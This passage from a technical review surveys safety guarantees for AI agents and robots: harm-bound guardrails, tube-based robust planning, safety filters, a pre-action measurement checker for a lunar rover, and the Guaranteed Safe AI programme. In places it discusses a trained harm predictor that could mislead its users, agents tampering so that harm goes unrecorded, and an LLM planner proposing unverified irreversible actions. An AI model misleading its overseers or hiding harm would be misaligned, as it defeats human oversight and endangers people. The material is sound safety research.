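The proof for independent data relies on the true theory eventually having the highest posterior probability. The cautious theory is defined as the one with the largest product of posterior and predicted harm. When the true theory's posterior is at least as high as the cautious theory's, its predicted harm can't be higher, because its product is no larger. Bengio and colleagues prove that this bound holds after enough observations, but their theorem doesn't give the number required.

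An agent's actions affect what it observes next, so the data it collects are usually not independent. For such data, the bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ if the guardrail uses the highest harm estimate among all theories whose posterior probability is above a threshold. The threshold must be lower than δ times the true theory's prior probability. The true theory is then likely to be included, because its posterior rarely falls far below its prior.

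If the true theory has a prior probability of one in 1,000 and δ is 5%, the threshold must be below one in 20,000. Any theory with a probability above the threshold can block an action, so one far-fetched theory that predicts disaster from every movement could stop the arm until enough data lower that theory's probability below the threshold. The designers also don't know the true theory's prior probability, so they can't be sure that the threshold is low enough.

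The guarantee fails if the true theory is not among those considered, much as SafeCommit's does when the true world is missing. It also requires enough computing power to estimate the posterior probabilities accurately. Someone must define harm as an event that either happens or doesn't, or at least supply informative data about it. Bengio and colleagues leave this to future work. They also consider tampering, in which an agent reaches an unusual state where harm occurs but the system records that it did not.

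A later paper from LawZero, the organisation where Bengio works on safer AI, examines whether training might produce a harm predictor that misleads its users. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a predictor that learns from a fixed dataset and is never rewarded for the effects of its answers. A guardrail withholds an output if the predicted log-odds of harm from releasing it exceed those from withholding it by more than a threshold. The odds are the probability of harm divided by the probability of no harm. The guardrail compares the two options because withholding an output can also cause harm.

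Their theorem limits the probability that training yields a predictor that remains dangerous behind this guardrail. Such a predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. The proof assumes that these predictors are rare among those training could produce and that training doesn't favour them. The theorem does not cover mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, or deliberate misuse by people. It measures danger by the ideal posterior given the available data, so if the data contain no sign of a hazard, the guardrail may allow a harmful action even when the predictor is perfectly honest.

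## Guarantees for a whole run: robust planning and run-time checks

Small risks at each decision add up over a run. Control engineers therefore try to bound the model's error at every step, then plan so that the machine stays within its limits for any error within that bound. Another approach leaves the planner unchanged and puts a separate check between it and the machine. Both can give guarantees about real runs, but only under assumptions about model errors or sensors that need testing.

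### Limits on predicted cost

Researchers in safe reinforcement learning often give an agent a cost that counts safety violations, separate from its reward. The planner then discards every plan whose predicted cost is above a limit. Latyshev, Gorbov and Panov (2025) point out in *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* that with a three-step horizon and a limit of one violation per plan, an agent could still commit about 70 violations in a 200-step episode.

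That figure corresponds to one violation every three steps. An agent that replans after each step could commit a violation in all 200 steps, even though every plan satisfies the limit. It could repeatedly accept a three-step plan whose only violation is in the first step, and carry out only that step before replanning.

A limit close to zero prevents this, but in their tests very low limits also kept the agent from exploring, so it learned little. Their planner, SPOWL, has no fixed limit. It trains a cautious policy alongside the world model and keeps a plan only if the plan's predicted cost is no higher, and its predicted reward no lower, than the average for that policy's plans. If no plan qualifies, it uses the policy's plans.

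On seven simulated tasks, the trained agent's average cost per episode was between 0.3 and 5.4, compared with 34 to 179 for TD-MPC2, which ignores safety. This is a large improvement, but nothing in the method limits the difference between predicted and real cost. The agent also has to take dangerous actions during training to learn which ones are dangerous. Based on the reported cost rates, it accumulates about 50,000 to 140,000 units of cost per task over five million training steps.

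### Planning inside a tube

Robust MPC plans for the difference between prediction and reality. Suppose a cart must not pass position 20. At each step the controller moves it by u, and an error w of at most 1 in either direction pushes it off course:

$$
x'=x+u+w,\qquad |w|\le 1 .
$$

The planner predicts a path z from planned movements v, assuming no errors. If the cart simply carries out those movements, its distance from the planned path can grow by 1 at every step. After ten steps it may be 10 past its planned position, so the planner has to keep the plan's tenth position at or below 10.

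A feedback controller can prevent this growth. Suppose it corrects half of the current deviation at each step:

$$
u=v-\tfrac12(x-z),\qquad\text{so that}\qquad e'=\tfrac12 e+w ,
$$

where e = x − z is the deviation. If e is at most 2, then the next deviation is at most 1 + 1 = 2, so it never exceeds 2. The band of positions within 2 of the plan is called a tube. The planner keeps the planned path at or below 18, and the real cart then stays at or below 20 however the errors fall.

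These corrections need some of the motor's power. If the motor can move the cart by at most 3 per step and the corrections may need 1, the plan can use at most 2.

Raković and Mayne (2005), in *A Simple Tube Controller for Efficient Robust Model Predictive Control*, prove the general result for linear systems. Let X and U be the permitted states and controls, R the tube's cross-section and ν the feedback rule. The planner requires

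$$
z_k\in X\ominus R,\qquad v_k\in U\ominus \nu(R),
$$

where ⊖ means shrinking the first set by the second. The feedback has to keep every deviation in R inside R for every permitted error. After each step, the real state is then still inside the tube around the old plan. With a suitable terminal set, the rest of that plan can be extended by a safe action, so the planner always has a valid plan, as it does in the proof for exact models. This time, however, the real state also respects its limits.

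The margins can be large. In Raković and Mayne's example, two numbers describe the state, with limits of 1.85 and 2, and errors of up to 0.5 affect both. The tube calculated from their feedback rule extends 0.925 and 1 from the plan, so the planner may use only half of each limit. The corrections can use 0.88 of the 2.4 units of control.

Without feedback, the margins would be even larger. According to *Model predictive control for linear uncertain systems using integral quadratic constraints* (2021), feedback makes the method much less conservative by keeping the tube small. In *Region of Attraction Estimation for Linear Quadratic Regulator* (2026), which covers a two-wheeled balancing robot, the tube widens along the plan. Each margin after the first equals the first margin plus 0.815 times the previous one, so the margins level off at about 5.4 times the first.

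If the error bound is too large, no plan is possible. If the cart's errors could reach 3, corrections would need all 3 units of motor power, and the planner could not move the cart at all. *Data-Driven Sparse Identification and Robust Tube-Based Predictive Control for Multivariable Chaotic Systems* (2026) notes that the tightened sets must have room inside them, and that the designer otherwise has to assume smaller errors or shorten the time between control updates. But if the designer picks a smaller bound because it leaves room for a plan, the machine's actual errors may exceed that bound, and the proof does not cover that case.

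### A tube for a learned world model

Nobody knows in advance how large a learned world model's errors can be. In *Pixels to Proofs*, Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026) estimate a bound on these errors with conformal prediction and build a tube from it. Their planner, SLS², works from camera images in five steps.

1. An encoder turns each image into 5 or 12 numbers, depending on the task. The state consists of these numbers and their change since the previous image.
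2. The researchers compare the world model's predictions with recorded transitions. From the errors, they calculate an ellipsoid that should contain the next error with a chosen probability.
3. A classifier c estimates whether a state satisfies the task's constraint. It learns from images that a simulator has labelled, and the researchers set its threshold η so that it catches a chosen share of the violating images in a separate set.
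4. The planner optimises the path and the feedback together. It uses system level synthesis, which works with the controlled system's responses to errors and which *A System Level Approach to Tube-based Model Predictive Control* (2021) had already connected to tubes.
5. The planner looks for a path whose whole tube satisfies the constraint and stays in a region that contains about 90% of the calibration states.

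At step k of the plan, the constraint is

$$
c(z_k)\;\ge\;\eta+\tau_k ,
$$

where z_k is the planned encoded state and τ_k is the margin that the tube requires.

Their theorem is that the encoded state and the commands stay inside the tube for a whole plan of T steps with probability at least 1 − δ. The proof allows each step a failure probability of δ/T and adds these up. It assumes that the errors during execution are exchangeable with the calibration errors. This assumption may fail because the calibration data come from the same expert runs as the training data, whereas the planner chooses its own actions. Keeping the tube in the familiar region makes a failure less likely but does not rule it out.

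The proof also treats the world model, a neural network, as linear near the planned path, and it leaves no margin for the error in this approximation.

Finally, the theorem covers only one plan, which is 5 steps long for one task and 10 for the other two. Nath and colleagues set the calibration failure level to 10% for two tasks and 40% for the third. If these are the failure probabilities for a whole plan, dividing them evenly allows each step a 1% to 4% chance of failure. Over a longer run, these chances would add up to 100% after 25 to 100 steps, depending on the task, after which the theorem guarantees nothing about the run.

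Nath and colleagues tested SLS² on three simulated tasks, with 35 start and goal pairs for each. A two-jointed arm had to avoid folding back on itself, a gripper had to carry a cube without rising above 9 centimetres, and two arms had to move a rope over an obstacle. The table shows the percentage of trials without a violation.

| Planner | Folding arm | Cube | Rope |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 0 | 0 | 54.3 |
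| Constraint on the predicted path only | 100 | 30.6 | 69.4 |
| SLS² | 100 | 94.3 | 100 |

The second row is close to a direct test of a guardrail on predicted states. Its planner uses the same world model, classifier and threshold as SLS² but no tube. On the cube task, it broke the constraint in about 70% of trials. Some of these failures may come from the optimiser, which does not run to convergence and so may return a path that breaks the constraint even in the model. Still, adding the tube reduced the violations to 2 in 35 trials and increased planning time per step by only about 4%.

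Even with no violations in 35 trials, the true violation rate could still be as high as about 8%, at the 95% confidence level. Nath and colleagues also used the planner to move a rope with two real robot arms, but without tubes or constraints.

### Filters that override the planner

A safety filter lets another system choose the actions and changes an action only when it cannot find a safe way to continue afterwards. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, describe a filter that works with any learning agent, or with a human driver. When the agent proposes an action a, the filter solves

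$$
\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{N-1}}\lVert a-u_0\rVert
$$

over plans that respect tightened limits and end in a terminal set where a known controller keeps the system safe. If some safe plan starts with a, the filter carries out a unchanged. Otherwise it carries out the closest action that does start a safe plan.

The rest of that plan is a backup. If the filter finds no full-length plan at the next step, it steers the system to the terminal set in the steps that remain, which the previous plan has shown to be possible. Once the system is there, the known controller takes over. For example, if a driver keeps accelerating towards a wall, the filter brakes at the last safe moment. It does not intervene if the driver brakes early enough to stop.

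Finding a safe plan is usually easier than finding a good one. The designers can also replace the agent without redoing the proof, because the proof depends on the model but not on how the agent chooses actions. For any amount of tightening, the guarantee holds if the model error is small enough, but the theorem doesn't specify how small. The probability that the error stays within its bound must also cover every step, however long the run is.

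In Wabersich and Zeilinger's test, an agent learned to swing a simulated pendulum upright without letting it go more than 5 degrees past the top. It succeeded after eight attempts, about 30 seconds of experience, and never broke the limit. The filter intervened less often as the model improved. They used simulations to choose how much to tighten the limits. With their values, the limits are 38% narrower by the end of a 20-step plan, and the same formula would leave no room by the end of a 58-step plan.

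Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021), in *Predictive control barrier functions*, warn that minor deviations from the model assumptions can leave a filter in a state from which no backup plan works. They add a second planning problem that allows violations of the system's limits but penalises them, so it always has a solution. They prove that this steers the system back towards states where the original filter works, though the system may break its limits on the way.

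For models learned by neural networks, Frauenknecht, Kesper and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics*, propose a filter called UPSi. An ensemble of networks predicts the next state and how much it varies at random. For each state and action, UPSi computes how much of the total uncertainty is due to randomness rather than to disagreement among the networks. Averaged over the numbers in the state, this share has to stay above a threshold:

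$$
\frac{\text{random variance}}{\text{random variance}+\text{variance between networks}}\;\ge\;\xi .
$$

The whole tube must stay where this condition holds, which is meant to stop the planner from exploiting the model in unfamiliar regions. Unlike SLS², UPSi also adds a margin for the error of its linear approximation.

The proof assumes that wherever the networks agree, their predictions are right on average and do not understate the randomness. This assumption fails if the networks agree on a wrong prediction, as in the earlier example of the full cup. In experiments with a simplified version of UPSi, Frauenknecht and colleagues report substantially fewer safety problems during learning than with earlier filters based on neural networks. This is evidence that the approach helps in practice, but because the version was simplified, the experiments do not test the theorem's guarantee.

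### Hazards that the filter cannot detect

Other filters work on a world model's encoded states and learn which of them are recoverable. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy proposed one in 2025 that uses a network to estimate whether a recovery policy could still prevent a failure from a given state. The filter predicts the state that the proposed action would lead to. If the network's estimate for that state is too low, the recovery policy acts instead.

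Such a filter needs no terminal set and no hand-written description of the danger, but its estimate is another learned value function. When Nath and colleagues rebuilt this design for their three tasks, it prevented violations in every trial with the folding arm, in none with the cube and in 37% with the rope. Without the filter, the planner avoided violations in 54% of the rope trials, though the difference could be chance. A version tuned by the filter's inventors might do better. According to Nath and colleagues, the network failed to distinguish safe rope states from unsafe ones. The recovery policy was also trained inside the world model, so it could share the model's errors.

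A filter that works on encoded states can't respond to a hazard that the encoder leaves out, and neither can a guardrail. For instance, a kitchen robot with only an ordinary camera can't tell a hot metal plate from a cold one that looks the same.

A calibrated tube doesn't help, because its width depends on the difference between the predicted and encoded states. If neither state contains the temperature, that difference can be tiny. The robot would then have a narrow tube and a high calculated probability of staying inside it, even while a cloth burned on the plate. The Cruise car that dragged a pedestrian had the same kind of gap in its state.

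### Measuring before irreversible actions

If predictions may miss a hazard, a designer can require the agent to measure the facts that safety depends on. *Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics* (Huang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) does this for a simulated rover that repairs equipment and delivers cargo at a base near the Moon's south pole. A language model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, plans the work, and a separate program, Thoth, decides which of the model's proposed actions the rover may carry out.

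In one task, a power unit has failed and the only spare module is broken. The working modules are in units that are switched on, and pulling one out permanently damages its connector. The rover needs permission from Earth, but permission takes about five minutes to arrive and Earth will soon set below the horizon. A planner that assumes permission will come may pull out a module before Earth refuses.

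Thoth records each relevant fact, such as whether a shelf is empty, as true, false or undecided. Only trusted survey data and measurements can settle a fact. The planner's statements can't, and neither can the base's inventory, which may be out of date. Thoth then applies a different rule to each kind of action:

- The rover may carry out a reversible action unless it knows that one of the action's preconditions is false. A wrong assumption here should cost only time.
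- The rover may carry out an irreversible action only when it knows that every precondition is true. If any is undecided, Thoth looks for the cheapest set of measurements that would settle them all. If no such measurements are possible in time, the rover stops.

Huang and colleagues prove that no irreversible action is carried out when any of its preconditions is false, whatever the planner proposes and however wrong the inventory is. The proof follows the recorded facts step by step through the run. They are correct at the start, and each measurement adds only correct facts. An action changes only the facts listed as its effects, and Thoth marks those as undecided if the sensors cannot confirm them. The recorded facts are therefore still correct when Thoth checks the preconditions.

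This proof relies on assumptions about the sensors and the list of effects instead of assumptions about the planner. In 21,000 simulated trials with perfect measurements, the rover carried out no hazardous action, as the theorem requires. An alternative rule that allowed any action not known to be unsafe led to a hazardous action in about 7% of the trials.

Huang and colleagues also ran 58 missions in a detailed physical simulation with the language model as planner. The model proposed 19 irreversible actions with undecided preconditions, the researchers inserted four more, and Thoth blocked all 23. Under the rival rule, the rover carried out all 21 such actions in 36 missions, and eight of them were hazardous.

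The sensors in these missions were wrong in 0.72% of readings. In separate trials, the researchers reversed readings at random to see how much error the method tolerates. They found no hazardous action in 5,000 trials with error rates of up to 2%, two in 1,000 trials at 5%, and four in 1,000 at 10%. Hazardous actions were rare because a wrong reading does harm only if it concerns a precondition of an irreversible action. But the errors in these trials were independent. Huang and colleagues have not yet tested what happens when something like a shadow makes several readings wrong at once, which could be more dangerous.

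The measurements were usually quick, but getting into position could take far longer. In 17 of 19 cases before an irreversible action, the rover had to read one label, which took 5.7 seconds. In one delivery task, the rover was already holding the cargo and had to put it down, read the label and pick it up again, which took about eight minutes.

The theorem's main weakness is the list that separates reversible from irreversible actions. Picking up and placing objects counts as reversible, but the rover dropped an object in 10 of 196 such actions, and it cannot pick anything up from the ground. In five of the 58 missions, the planner gave up because an item was out of reach. These failures violated no theorem, because the designers had classified the actions by what normally happens. A rule of this kind would protect a person near a robot arm only if the designers treated every fast movement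 near people as irreversible and gave the robot sensors that reliably detect them.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues proposed a general version of these methods in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). Their programme has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how an AI system's actions affect the world. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification in the world model, or a proved bound on the probability that it doesn't. People can check this proof without trusting the system.

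LeCun's planner has a learned world model and guardrails, which correspond to the proposal's first two parts, but it has no verifier. Its search tests only the rollouts it generates, while a verifier has to cover everything the world model allows. Yoshua Bengio, a co-author of the proposal, later worked on bounding the probability of harm under competing theories, which is one attempt to supply the guarantee a verifier would give.

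Critics object that a proof covers only the modelled world. Andrew Dickson argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that nobody has models of people, bodies or societies detailed enough to prove that an AI system will not harm them, and that nobody could measure the starting conditions such models would need. An engineer might correctly prove that a robot never hits anyone in a model where people walk at up to two metres per second, but the real robot could still hit a child running faster than that.

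Supporters of the programme accept that the guarantees are relative to a model, but reply that a model need not be exact if it is cautious enough. It can allow for a range of outcomes, as a tube does. In the example, the engineer could assume a much higher walking speed. The model also needs to cover only the system's job, such as running a power grid, rather than the whole world. While the system runs, a monitor can compare observations with the model and switch to a simple backup controller when they disagree.

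These replies work best when the monitor detects a mismatch before it does harm. Suppose the cart with the limit of 20 is following a plan at 18, and its deviation is already 2. An error of 1.5, which exceeds the assumed bound, takes the deviation to 2.5 and the cart to 20.5. The monitor detects that the model was wrong only after the cart has passed the limit. The same error in the middle of the track would leave plenty of time to stop. A designer can add more margin near the limit, but must guess how large unexpected errors might be. A hazard that no sensor detects, such as the hot plate, never triggers the monitor.

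The 2026 results provide parts of such a system for narrow tasks. SLS² learns both its world model and its constraint from images, but its guarantee is probabilistic, covers a few steps at a time and depends on exchangeability. Thoth's guarantee covers whole runs and any planner, but people wrote its model by hand, with about 360 facts and two kinds of irreversible action. To extend either guarantee to a general-purpose home robot, developers would need both a model that includes the people in the home and a specification of harm that the robot can check with its sensors.
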